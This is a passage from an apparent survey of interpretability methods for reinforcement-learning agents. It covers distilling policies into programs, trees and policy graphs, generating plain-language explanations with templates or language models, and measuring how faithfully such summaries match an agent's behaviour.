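Verma and colleagues' framework, PIRL, starts with a purpose-built language that has constants, arithmetic, `if` statements and two functions that work on the history of sensor readings. `peek` retrieves one past reading, and `fold` combines several recent ones, for example by adding them. Even this small language allows far too many programs to search, so a person also writes a sketch, a grammar that fixes the general shape of the program. For the racing car, the sketch allowed PID controllers with `if` statements to switch between them. The search had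 to find the conditions, the sensors and all the numbers.

A trained neural network guides the search, which the researchers call neurally directed program search, or NDPS:

1. Let the network drive a lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
2. Generate programs that fit the sketch and act much like the network on those records. Try them on the track and keep the one with the highest reward.
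3. Drive a lap with the current program and add it to the records, labelled with the network's actions as in DAgger.
4. Produce variants of the program by replacing parts of it, trying short variants first. Tune the numbers in each, and keep the variant whose actions are closest to the network's.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops rising.

A small change to a program can abruptly change the reward for a whole lap, so the reward gives the search little guidance. The network helps because the search can instead minimise the distance between the program's actions and the network's, which is easier. To tune the program's numbers, Verma and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to estimate which values are worth trying next.

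They then removed parts of the method one at a time, allowing 12 hours for each search. The tracks came from TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, and the table gives the average time per lap:

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program, full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without `if` statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07.09 | none found |
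| Program found without step 3 | none found | none found |
| Program found without a sketch | none found | none found |

The sketch and the extra laps were indispensable, while `if` statements made almost no difference on the easier track.

The acceleration program for Aalborg aims for an engine speed of 0.44 when the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. The steering and acceleration programs together use two of the 29 available sensors, for track position and engine speed. An inspector can therefore tell straight away that the car can react only after its position or engine speed has changed, so it doesn't slow down for a bend ahead.

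That is a fact about the program, though, and shouldn't be attributed to the network. On the Aalborg track, the network was 49 seconds a lap faster, and its steering varied far more, with a standard deviation of 0.90 against the program's 0.25. NDPS uses the network to guide its search for a good replacement policy and keeps programs that earn more reward, so close agreement with the network isn't the final aim.

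### Did the program drive better, or just more slowly?

The programs also coped better with unfamiliar conditions. Verma and colleagues tried them on four new tracks, and they finished all four, while the networks crashed on each after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. When the researchers blocked the position and engine-speed sensors half the time on the Aalborg track, the program drove 1,477 metres before crashing and the network drove 71.

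Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs survived new tracks because they drove slowly. The networks had trained on the following reward, with $\beta = 1$:

$$\beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

$V$ is the speed, $\theta$ the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ the distance from the centre line. Halving $\beta$ reduces the reward for speed, which makes the driver more cautious. Of 30 networks trained this way on the easier track, 13 learned to complete laps, and roughly 70 to 75 per cent of those also finished each of the two new tracks. Of the 15 trained on Aalborg, only 4 learned to complete laps, but all 4 finished both new tracks.

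Slow driving therefore explains much of the advantage that the earlier experiment seemed to show for programs. It also had a drawback, as 28 of the 45 cautious networks never learned to get round their training track. This doesn't weaken the case for writing policies as programs so that people can read them, but an inspector shouldn't assume that a policy will be safe in new places just because it is short.

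### PROPEL: improving a program through a network

In NDPS the network stays fixed, and it may drive in a way that no program in the language can imitate. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PROPEL to deal with this. It alternates between improving a program with a neural correction and turning the result back into a program:

1. Start with a program $\pi$, such as a simple hand-written controller.
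2. Keep the program fixed and train a network $f$ to correct it, so that the combined driver is $h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$. A small $\lambda$ keeps the correction small.
3. Search for a new program that imitates $h$, again with a DAgger-style loop.
4. Return to step 2 with the new program.

Suppose the program steers at 0.30 entering a certain bend and the network learns to add 0.05. The next program then has to produce 0.35 there. If the programming language can't express "add 0.05 on bends like this one", the improvement is lost in step 3, and the next correction starts from whatever the new program could reproduce. The researchers call step 3 "projection", by analogy with finding the nearest point on a surface.

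They also prove a bound on the average cost of the programs over $T$ rounds, compared with the best program in the language:

$$\text{extra cost} = O\!\left(\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T}+\epsilon}+\beta\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the noise in the learning signal, $\beta$ its bias (unrelated to the $\beta$ in the driving reward) and $\epsilon$ the error in each projection. Under this result, projection errors don't build up from round to round. The proof assumes that cost is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the policy, and nobody knows whether that holds for a racing car.

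The team ran PROPEL 25 times on each of five tracks, with programs and also with trees. The entries below are the median lap time in seconds and the share of runs that crashed, for three of the tracks:

| Driver | G-Track | Aalborg | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written starting program | 313 / 0% | 244 / 0% | 403 / 0% |
| Neural network | 79 / 24% | 101 / 40% | no lap / 92% |
| NDPS program | 108 / 24% | 163 / 40% | no lap / 92% |
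| VIPER tree | 84 / 24% | 111 / 40% | no lap / 92% |
| PROPEL program | 94 / 4% | 147 / 12% | 257 / 16% |
| PROPEL tree | 78 / 4% | 110 / 16% | 236 / 36% |

The programs and trees copied from a fixed network crashed exactly as often as the network. PROPEL's versions crashed less, largely because they started from a slow controller that never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from trained networks instead, the resulting policies failed on several tracks.

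PROPEL's trees were faster than its programs on every track, but the programs crashed less on the harder tracks and did better on new ones. Even so, a program trained on G-Track typically completed only one of the other four tracks, and one trained on Aalborg completed three.

### INTERPRETER: from an oblique tree to Python

Somebody has to write the sketch for NDPS and the language for PROPEL. INTERPRETER, the method that Kohler and colleagues used in their test of VIPER's weights, avoids this work by fitting an oblique tree and translating it into Python. It runs in minutes on a laptop processor:

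1. Mask every feature that never changes, such as the position of a ladder in the Atari game Kangaroo.
2. Add the difference between each pair of the remaining features, so that a test can use the distance between a paddle and a ball, or the change in a position since the last frame.
3. Record 10,000 steps of play with the network's action in each, and fit a tree with a limited number of leaves.
4. Continue with DAgger, adding 10,000 steps of the latest tree's own play each time, until there are ten trees.
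5. Try out all ten and keep the one that scores best in the task.
6. Convert it to nested `if` and `else` statements, and merge branches that lead to the same action.

The first step makes the second feasible. For Seaquest, a submarine game, masking cut the features from 172 to 54, and so the pairs of features from 14,706 to 1,431. Without masking, the method ran out of memory on the larger games.

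Programs made from trees of 64 nodes, or about 32 leaves, matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games. Trees restricted to one feature per test did not come close, however many nodes they had. On simulated robots, the programs matched the network on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed on Walker2d and Hopper, which have to balance on two legs and one leg respectively. Adding nodes did not help. Each leaf gives a fixed action, which may be too coarse for balancing, although the researchers attributed the failure more generally to the complexity of the networks' policies.

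These programs are still trees, with no loops and no memory beyond the previous positions included in their features. Writing them in Python makes them easy for a person to edit, as Kohler and colleagues did for Pong and Seaquest. Named sub-routines can also help, as in Tennis, where no program of up to 64 nodes could match the network. The researchers made one 32-node program for play above the net and another for play below it. A third piece of code compares the players' vertical positions on the screen and calls the appropriate program. The combination outscored a single 64-node program, and a reader can study each half separately.

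Kohler and colleagues also tried INTERPRETER on crop management, where it copied a human expert's rule instead of a trained agent. In a simulator of maize growth, the expert applied 27 units of fertiliser 39 days after sowing, 35 units after 45 days and 54 units after 80 days. INTERPRETER's program reproduced all of these decisions. An agronomist confirmed that the features the program used made sense, since maize needs different amounts of nitrogen at different stages of growth.

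The program is still harder to read than the calendar it copied. It uses tests such as `nitrogen - days_planting < -39.50`, which subtracts a number of days from an amount of nitrogen. If "nitrogen" means the amount applied so far, and none has been applied, this test is an awkward way to check that more than 39 days have passed. INTERPRETER can only use single features and differences between them, and it isn't designed to favour the ones a farmer would use. The program therefore has perfect fidelity but doesn't express the expert's rule in its simplest form.

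### Memory, loops and programs written by language models

Some behaviour depends on what the agent was doing a moment ago. Rajabpour and colleagues describe a car that has to leave a tight parking space. An earlier method, PSM, represents the car's policy as a state machine, which has a small number of modes and rules for switching between them. In one mode, the car drives forward and to the left until it is within 0.30 of the car in front. In the other, it reverses to the right. The car alternates between the two until it is clear. Halfway along the space, the same distances require different actions depending on the current mode, so a tree that receives only the distances can't reproduce this behaviour. Adding the car's last action to the tree's inputs would be enough, because that action shows which way the car was going.

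It is easier to read a state machine than to train one. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines to get out of a space, and only two succeeded from all 100 starting positions in both the training spaces and the tighter test spaces. None of 15 neural networks succeeded from every position in the test spaces, but their average success rate there was slightly higher, at 18 per cent compared with 16 per cent for the state machines.

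State machines can also describe an existing agent that has memory. Saulières reviews work that turns recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, into Moore machines, in which the current state alone determines the action. In some environments, a few memory states were enough to represent the agent's policy.

Loops matter when the number of steps isn't known in advance. Karel, a simple language for a robot on a grid, has `while` and `repeat`, so one short program can move the robot along a corridor of any length. A network can sometimes learn equivalent behaviour. When Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network only the cells around the robot and its last action, it learned four of five Karel tasks on small grids and then solved them on 100 by 100 grids.

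They therefore designed a maze that was harder for networks, with few walls to follow. To produce the program, they used FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic test scores them over successive rounds. The language model was Qwen 2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, and each program's score was the return it earned. After 21 rounds, the model had written breadth-first search in Python, a standard algorithm that explores all positions one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on. This program solved mazes of 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 cells, while a neural network with memory averaged a return of about 0.1 out of 1 at each size.

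The comparison is somewhat uneven. It rests on a single run of FunSearch, and breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant positions, which a robot in a maze can't do. Breadth-first search is also a standard textbook algorithm, so the model may have recalled it without discovering anything about the maze.

Kohler and colleagues warn that a language model asked to explain the equations of a game-playing agent's policy may draw on what it already knows about the game. Code written by a language model is easier to check than such an explanation, because an inspector can run the code and compare its actions with the agent's.

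### Programs for scheduling a factory

ProRL also finds programs without a network to guide it. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, designed it for job-shop scheduling, where each job consists of operations on particular machines and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Their language has `if` statements, five measurements of the state of the factory and five rules of thumb that manufacturers already use. The program chooses which rule to apply at each moment. They print this example:

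```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    use MWR
elif -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    use LOR
else:
    use SPT
```

AM and AO are the shares of machines and of operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure how evenly the machines' load, the jobs' remaining time and the shortest remaining operation times are spread. MWR favours the job with the most work remaining, LOR the one with the fewest operations remaining, and SPT the shortest operation. If all five measurements are 0.5, the first sum is about 0.24 and the program uses MWR. If ST rises to 0.8, the first sum falls to −0.32 and the second is 0.45, so the program switches to LOR.

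ProRL's search has two levels. The outer level changes the program's structure by replacing a branch or rule at random, and the inner level tunes the weights with Bayesian optimisation. The best candidate becomes the starting point for the next round. Hu and colleagues report that the resulting programs beat both the usual rules of thumb and neural schedulers on eight public benchmarks, even with only 100 training episodes. On large problems, they came close to or beat a conventional solver given an hour for each.

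A factory manager will know what MWR and SPT do, so the actions are much easier to understand than a list of job assignments. The conditions are harder to understand because each combines five measurements with different weights, and most people would need a calculator to predict when the program will switch rules.

### Graphs that show what happens next

Even a readable program gives only the agent's action in the current situation. To predict where the agent will end up, a reader has to work out how the environment will respond and then run the program again in their head. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) presents a summary that also shows how the agent moves from one situation to the next. In its abstracted policy graph, each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow shows the agent's action and the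 probability that it leads to the next group.

In one version of the test problem, a production task, the agent has to make item 1, which needs items 3 and 4. Making item 3 also uses up an item 4, so the best sequence when starting with nothing is 4, 3, 4, 1. A tree could give the right next item for every combination of parts in stock, but readers would have to trace the whole process to discover that the agent makes item 4 twice. In a graph, they can see this by following the arrows.

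To build the graph, the algorithm first groups recorded states by the agent's action, then splits the groups using features that are either present or absent. It measures the importance of a feature $f$ within a group by

$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0 p_1}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of states without and with the feature, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average returns that the agent expects in them. If half the states have the feature, and the expected return is −2 with it and −6 without it, the importance is 2 in size. The experiments used a threshold of 1, so the algorithm would split this group. It always splits on the most important feature it can find, and stops when none exceeds the threshold. Counting the recorded moves between groups then gives the probabilities on the arrows.

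Topin and Veloso tested problems with between 32 and more than a billion states, and the graphs stayed small. The number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items, even though each extra item doubles the number of states. The graph predicted the agent's later actions correctly every time when each action had only one possible outcome. When outcomes were random, its accuracy declined gradually for predictions further ahead, partly because the graph applies average probabilities to all the states in a group, whatever happened before. The agents' policies were computed exactly, so the results don't show how well the method handles a neural network's errors.

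The arrows describe the environment as well as the agent. If a machine in the factory becomes less reliable, the probabilities will be wrong even though the policy hasn't changed. Grouping states by expected return can also combine states from which the agent goes on to do different things of equal value. That difference may matter to an inspector who wants to know which of two goals the agent is pursuing. Saulières describes a later kind of policy graph that defines its states with logical predicates instead, so whoever writes the predicates can keep such states separate.

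### What the language leaves out

A program search returns the best program it can find in the language it is given, and that program doesn't show what the language couldn't express. For instance, a program written in a language without memory can't keep the warehouse robot on its way to the charger. The sketch for the racing car assumed PID control, so finding a PID controller is no evidence that the network drives like one.

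Missing features have the same effect. Kohler and colleagues point out that a program for Seaquest can't respond to the submarine's oxygen level if the features don't include it. In Ms. Pac-Man, software that extracts the objects on the screen may treat the maze walls as background, although players need to see them.

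## How is a trained agent described in ordinary language?

Many people who will work alongside an agent can read a paragraph but not a decision tree or a program. Researchers have produced these plain-language descriptions in four ways. The oldest fills in sentence templates. The other three use a language model, which either summarises records of the agent's behaviour, rewords part of a decision tree, or runs explanation tools and reports the results. A language model produces more natural prose than a template, but its description of the agent may be false.

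### Filling in a template

Hayes and Shah's system of 2017 answers questions such as "When do you recharge?" in a fixed form of words. Somebody first has to choose a list of predicates, which here are yes-or-no descriptions of a state, and give each one a wording such as "the battery is low". The rest is automatic:

1. Run the agent and record its states and actions.
2. Work out which predicates hold in each recorded state.
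3. Collect every combination of predicates in which the agent took the action in question.
4. Simplify this collection with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for shortening logical expressions.
5. Put the wording of the remaining predicates into a sentence.

Suppose the warehouse robot has the predicates "battery low", "charger far away" and "carrying a load", which allow eight combinations. In the records, it went to recharge in all four combinations where the battery was low, and in the one where the battery was not low, the charger was far away and the robot had no load. The algorithm merges combinations that differ in only one predicate, which reduces these five to "I recharge when the battery is low, or when the charger is far away and I am not carrying a load."

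This text can't contain an invented habit, because every part of it comes from the records or the list of predicates. However, a single recharge counts as much as a thousand. If the robot had recharged once in each of the other three combinations, the simplified condition would be "always", and the system would have no specific condition to report.

The method in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) produced no explanation for pole-balancing or MountainCar. It gave each feature one predicate, high or low, so MountainCar's two features had only four combinations. A good MountainCar policy, such as the linear one, switches between pushing left and pushing right along a sloping line, and any combination that the line crosses contains both actions. Adding predicates would help, but the work grows roughly as $3^n/n$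 for $n$ predicates, or about 5,900 for 10 predicates and 174 million for 20.

Terra and colleagues' own method takes frequency into account. It divides each feature into levels such as low, medium and high, using a small decision tree to choose the boundaries. It then groups similar states in which the agent took the same action, and in each group keeps the most common combinations of levels until they cover, for example, 70 per cent of the states. If all of these combinations have a high speed, the text includes "speed is high", but if their speeds differ, it leaves speed out. A template joins the conditions from the different groups with "or".

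The result reads like a rule set written in words. One answer explains when a mobile-phone antenna tilts upwards, and its first condition alone covers interference, signal quality, signal strength, throughput and the current tilt. With five levels per feature, the explanations for an agent contained about 20 conditions on average. Terra and colleagues use a language model only to turn the user's question into a database query. They also tried three models for writing the text, and found that these left out some information and made mistakes in presenting the rest.

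### Asking a language model for the pattern

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, nevertheless gave a language model the whole job of finding patterns. Their agents live in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds with tasks such as fetching a key and unlocking a door. The method depends on a captioner, a component that turns observations and actions into sentences a language model can read. In MiniGrid a set of hand-written rules is enough. SySLLM then works as follows:

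1. Run the agent for 50 episodes. At each step, record the captioned observation, the captioned action (such as "turn left") and the reward so far.
2. Put all the records into one prompt, together with a description of the task and a list of things to look for, including recurring patterns, inconsistencies and how far the agent can see.
3. Have the model, GPT-4-turbo, write ten summaries.
4. Use a second model to turn each summary into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Average the ten vectors and measure each summary's distance from the average.
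5. Keep the summary that is fifth closest.

Of the ten summaries, Admoni and colleagues chose the fifth closest to the average as a compromise, because texts near the average tend to be general, while those far from it go into details of particular situations. This method compares the summaries only with one another, so it can exclude one that differs from the rest, but it can't remove an error that most of them share.

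The summaries covered seven agents, three of which faced the same key-and-door task. One saw every square in front of it, another saw only a 3 by 3 block, and the third acted at random. According to the summaries, the agent with the 3 by 3 view moved forward until it met an obstacle and followed the right-hand wall, while the random one repeatedly tried doors and dropped keys without using them. The description of wall-following is useful because a tree that tests one square at a time would not make that behaviour obvious.

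The full summary of the wide-view agent is less reassuring. It refers to 70 episodes, although there were 50. The number may have come from the prompt, which gives 70 as the maximum number of steps in an episode. The summary also describes the agent's vision as limited, although this agent had the wide view. The prompt had suggested that the agent might see only part of the grid. Finally, the summary reports no sign of the agent getting stuck. This agent failed in 7 per cent of 500 episodes, so three or four of the 50 recorded episodes probably ended in failure, and an inspector would want to know how.

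In *From Actions to Words*, a later version of this work, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues call the approach "abstractive", meaning that the text describes a strategy instead of showing selected examples of behaviour.

### Comparing the text with experts' notes

For the first version, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning. Three were assigned the two trained key-and-door agents, and the other three were assigned the four agents that had other tasks. Each student watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote a summary, following nearly the same instructions as the language model.

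The researchers broke all the summaries into separate points. Recall was the share of a student's points that also appeared in the SySLLM text, with half a mark for a partial match. If a student made six points, and four matched fully and one partly, recall was 4.5/6, or 0.75. For precision, the researchers showed each student the SySLLM points that the student hadn't made and asked whether they agreed. Precision was the share of SySLLM's points that the student had either made or accepted, again with half marks. Mean recall was 0.814 and mean precision was 0.819.

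The averages hide a good deal of disagreement between students. For the wide-view agent, recall was 0.500 against one student's notes and 0.917 against another's, although the SySLLM text was the same. And the students could only judge a claim against two minutes of video, so a plausible statement about a rare situation would have been hard for them to reject. (The team also tried the summaries on 192 members of the public, most of whom preferred them to video clips.)

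The summary of an agent that had to get past walls to a green square included the claim that it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". All three students who judged this claim rejected it. MiniGrid has no action for checking, and the agent receives everything in view at every step, whether or not it uses it. The captions mention walls whenever they are visible, and the language model may have mistaken this for a habit of the agent. An inspector would take the claim as evidence that the agent is cautious.

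### Putting a tree's tests into words

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, leave the language model with less to work out. Their main test is a search-and-rescue game with 20 rooms, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues the victims underneath. They explain an action in four steps:

1. Distil the agent into a decision tree with DAgger. This happens only once.
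2. For the state in question, follow the tree from its first test to a leaf and list every test on the way.
3. Translate each test into a short sentence with a template.
4. Give a language model this list and the agent's action, along with a description of the game and three examples of good explanations, and ask for the reason.

In one example, the engineer moves east and the path contains 32 tests. Most are statements like "room (3, 3) doesn't contain rubble" or "engineer is not in room (1, 4)", and the last is that room (2, 2) does contain rubble. A person wrote a two-sentence explanation as a model answer, saying that the engineer appears to be looking mainly for rubble and is going east to reach the rubble in room (2, 2).

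Each explanation covers one decision, so an inspector has to ask about many states to understand the whole policy. The system also explains a decision only when the tree and the agent choose the same action. The trees matched the agents' actions between 83 and 100 per cent of the time in the rescue game, 78 per cent in Pacman and 75 per cent in BabyAI, another grid world. A quarter of the BabyAI agent's decisions, the ones a simple model fails to capture, would therefore get no explanation.

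### Running tools to answer a question

*TalkToAgent*, by Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), bases its text on calculations made for each question. The system gives language models five roles. A coordinator reads the question and chooses a tool, the tool runs, and an explainer writes a short answer from the resulting charts. If a question requires new code, a coder writes it, an evaluator checks whether the code does what the user asked, and a debugger suggests repairs.

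The agent in the experiments controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and has to keep the two lower tanks at set levels. The tools cover three kinds of question:

| Question | What the tool computes | What the answer reported |
|---|---|---|
| Which measurement matters most at this moment? | Shapley values for each feature | The error in tank 2 has the most influence on pump 1 |
| What is the agent trying to achieve? | Simulated future rewards, split by objective and by time | It corrects tank 2 first, then balances both tanks |
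| Why not control the pumps differently? | A simulation of the alternative | Switching the pumps between two fixed voltages gives less stable levels and a lower reward |

Users can describe an alternative loosely, for example as "more conservative". The coordinator translates the phrase into a number $\alpha$, and the tool changes the agent's actions accordingly:

$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(a_t - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}})$$

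If a pump is at 4 volts and the agent moves it to 6 and holds it there, $\alpha = 0.3$ gives 4.6 volts, then 5.02, and so on. An aggressive setting of $\alpha = 1.5$ overshoots to 7 volts and then drops to 5.5.

Kim and colleagues tested the coordinator on 90 questions. GPT-4.1 chose the right kind of tool 97.5 per cent of the time with examples in the prompt and 96.6 per cent without. The smallest model they tried scored 88.7 per cent with examples and 85.0 per cent without. These scores measure the choice of tool, and the researchers assessed the final explanations only by reading them.

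When the target for a tank changes, its level sometimes moves the wrong way at first. A user asks whether doing the opposite of what the agent does would prevent this in tank 1. According to Kim and colleagues, the simulation showed that it did so immediately, but made the effect worse in tank 2 and worsened control overall. GPT-4.1 answered that opposite control amplifies the effect and destabilises both tanks. Its advice against opposite control is sound, but it left out the improvement in tank 1, which the user had asked about.

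TalkToAgent explains particular moments, and Kim and colleagues leave descriptions of whole policies to future work. TalkToAgent suits an inspector who already has a suspicion, perhaps from a tree or a written summary, and wants to test it.

### This agent, or any agent with the same task?

The main objection to text from language models is that it may describe how a task is normally done instead of what this agent does. SySLLM's prompt includes the goal of the task. If a similar prompt for CoinRun gave the goal as collecting the coin, a summary of the misgeneralising agent would very likely describe it as running to the coin, and nothing in the records from ordinary levels would contradict this. Some of SySLLM's published findings would be true of any competent agent. One finding is that an agent "prioritizes opening the red door before the blue door", which its task requires.

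Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports the objection. They used hand-written policies, so that they knew each agent's real strategy. A "rescue" agent deals with rubble and victims as soon as it finds them. A "search" agent explores every room first. A "fixed" agent ignores everything and follows a set pattern of movement. They then picked ambiguous states, in which the rescue and search agents would take the same action now but different actions at the next step. GPT-4 explained the action with the path from the tree, with a sample of the agent's recorded states and actions, or with neither. The table gives the share of explanations that named the right strategy:

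| Agent | Tree path | Recorded sample | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous states | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous states | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

In the last column, GPT-4 had no information about how the agent usually behaves. It assumed that the agent was trying to rescue people, which was usually right for the rescue agent. Anyone who checked the explanations only on an agent that behaved as expected would have thought them fairly accurate. The recorded sample did almost nothing to correct the assumption, even though the prompt also contained one worked example of each strategy.

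The same problem could affect SySLLM, which also relies on records, although its model receives 50 whole episodes described in words. SySLLM did recognise the random agent as unstructured, so a language model's expectations don't always override the records. But that agent almost never opened the door, and the prompt specifically asked about randomness. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal would be a much harder test.

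The tree path is the first reply to the objection, and a strong one on these figures. Its tests show which features the choice depended on. A path that contains only tests for unexplored rooms gives the model little basis for writing about rubble. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because GPT-4 read the tree path as plain sentences but the recorded sample and the bare observation as rows of ones and zeros. The printed instructions for the tree path also include a warning that the agent may not be acting optimally, which the other two sets of instructions for this game lack. These differences may account for some of the improvement. They can't explain why GPT-4 did so much better on the rescue agent than on the search agent when it had no tree path, since the format was the same for both.

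Explanations that identify the agent's strategy can still get the details wrong. In the ambiguous states, the explanations based on the tree path identified the search agent's exact destination only 35 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the fixed agent's next action, it was right 40 per cent of the time with the tree path and 65 per cent with the recorded sample. From the sample, it had picked up the agent's north-south movement but not the reason for it. The tree path contains only the information relevant to the current action, which may be of little use for predicting the next one.

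Zhang and colleagues also counted hallucinations, which are false statements in the text. They were much rarer when GPT-4 was given the tree path. Giving it the recorded sample sometimes led to more hallucinations than giving it no information, apparently because it wrote more cautiously when it was given less.

They then asked 29 people to mark false statements in the explanations, and found no significant link between the statements people marked and the ones that were false. They conclude that readers can't reliably detect hallucinations and that developers need to prevent them at the source. However, the estimate is very imprecise. The odds ratio is 1.62, and its standard error implies a 95 per cent interval from about 0.3 to 10, so the data don't rule out that readers are quite good at detecting hallucinations. Still, it would be unwise to depend on readers to catch such errors, particularly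 as some participants liked an explanation they knew didn't fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of a different agent.

### Turning the text back into rules

The second reply is to test the text as one would test a tree. Terra and colleagues convert each explanation into rules that predict an action for every state, then compare the predictions with what the agent did. Their procedure has four steps:

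1. Collect the conditions that the text gives for each action.
2. Weight each condition by how often the agent took that action when the condition held.
3. In a new state, add up the weights of the conditions that hold for each action, and predict the action with the highest total.
4. If no condition holds, use the one closest to the state.

In symbols, the predicted action is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{c \in C_a} \mathbf{1}[c \text{ holds in } s]\,\frac{N_{c,a}}{N_c}$$

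where $C_a$ is the set of conditions given for action $a$, $N_c$ is the number of recorded states in which $c$ holds, and $N_{c,a}$ is the number of those in which the agent took action $a$.

The weights matter because the same condition can appear under two actions. Suppose the text lists a low battery as a condition for the warehouse robot both to recharge and to work. If the robot recharged in 90 of 100 such states, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the rules predict "recharge". Someone who reads only the text can't tell which action is usual. Terra and colleagues therefore count these duplicates as a fault and adjust the boundaries between levels to reduce them.

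They scored the rules on at least 10,000 recorded steps for each of four tasks. These were pole-balancing, MountainCar, a lunar landing and the phone antennas:

| Text | Accuracy | F1-score |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, two levels per feature | 74.7 | 59.1 |
| All tasks, five levels | 80.2 | 75.1 |
| MountainCar, two levels | 87.9 | 60.9 |
| MountainCar, five levels | 91.6 | 86.9 |
| MountainCar, five levels with boundaries adjusted for F1 | 93.7 | 88.9 |

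In MountainCar, accuracy alone would hide a weakness in the two-level text, which predicts 88 per cent of actions but has an F1-score of only 61. If the F1-score gives each action equal weight, this gap is consistent with a text that describes two common actions well but almost entirely misses a third, rare one. Using five levels closes most of the gap but makes the text longer, with about 16 conditions instead of 8.

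Terra and colleagues also used the rules to control the tasks. In MountainCar, the best versions took an average of about 126 steps per episode, where 200 means failure. In pole-balancing, rules with an accuracy of about 73 per cent averaged only 17 per cent of the highest score, because a few wrong actions at critical moments are enough to drop the pole. With the antennas, the text that matched the agent's behaviour most closely, with an F1-score of 71, earned a total reward of 10.10, less than the 10.88 earned by a cruder text with a score of 59. The agent itself earned 11.08.

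The conversion is easy here because the text comes from a template, and each phrase corresponds to a known range of numbers. The phrases in SySLLM's prose don't. Someone would first have to define "follows the right-hand wall" in terms of squares and turns, write the definition as code, and count how often the short-sighted agent does it. A language model could draft the code, as TalkToAgent's coder does for alternative controllers, but an inspector would have to check that the code matches the sentence. A statement like "frequently checks for walls" couldn't be converted this way, because it doesn't predict any action.

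## How much of the agent's behaviour does a short summary miss?

The antenna rules that matched the agent's actions most closely earned less reward than a cruder version. This can happen because a summary may predict most of an agent's actions and still do the job badly, or do the job well in a different way. Neither the match in actions nor the reward shows whether the summary predicts what the agent does in dangerous situations, which an inspector also needs to know.

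### Three measures that can disagree

Suppose the warehouse robot takes a short cut down the forklift ramp whenever its battery is below 3 per cent, and a summary states that it always uses the main aisle. An inspector compares the two over 10,000 recorded steps:

| Situation | Steps | Robot's route | Summary's prediction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery at 3% or more | 9,900 | main aisle | main aisle | 100% |
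| Battery below 3% | 100 | forklift ramp | main aisle | 0% |
| All steps | 10,000 | | | 99% |

The summary has a fidelity of 99 per cent overall but 0 per cent in the dangerous state. Measuring its return would not reveal this mismatch either. If the summary controlled the robot, the robot would stay off the ramp and might well earn more than it does under the network, because the summary lacks the fault that the inspector is looking for.

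In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) measured return and fidelity separately. In MountainCar, they counted how often a distilled tree chose the same action as the network across a 100 by 100 grid of possible positions and speeds. This agreement predicted fairly well how well a tree would drive. But in a car-racing game with 12 possible actions, copies that matched the network on up to about 60 per cent of held-out frames could barely drive.

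In pole-balancing, a tree with only three tests balanced the pole as well as a network with 38,531 weights. For one type of tree, there was no clear link between agreement with the agent and score. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that their grid included many states that a competent controller seldom reaches, so mistakes there did not lower the score. Measuring agreement on an even grid counts a state the agent never visits as much as one it visits constantly, while measuring it on recorded play gives almost all the weight to routine states. An inspector should therefore ask for a separate fidelity figure for the dangerous states.

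A clear difference in return shows that two policies behave differently. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a tree distilled from an agent for LunarLander, a simulated Moon landing, scored 233 before pruning, while the agent scored 149. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scored 5,023 and the agent 8,898. The paper suggests that the LunarLander network had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. The LunarLander tree could be a useful replacement for the agent, but an inspector who read it would be studying a better policy than the one in use.

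A summary can match the agent's return and still behave differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) distilled a decision tree from an agent that balances a pendulum on a moving cart. Both the agent and the tree succeeded in all 50 test episodes, but the agent made smooth corrections while the tree switched rapidly between extreme pushes. This switching could wear out the motor on a real machine, but the score does not measure it.

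A copy can also match the agent's actions more often on average without achieving a higher return. *Generative Adversarial Simulator* (2020) explains that some sequences of actions matter more than others, such as finding a key to open a door. A copy that gets every action right except picking up the key will never get through the door.

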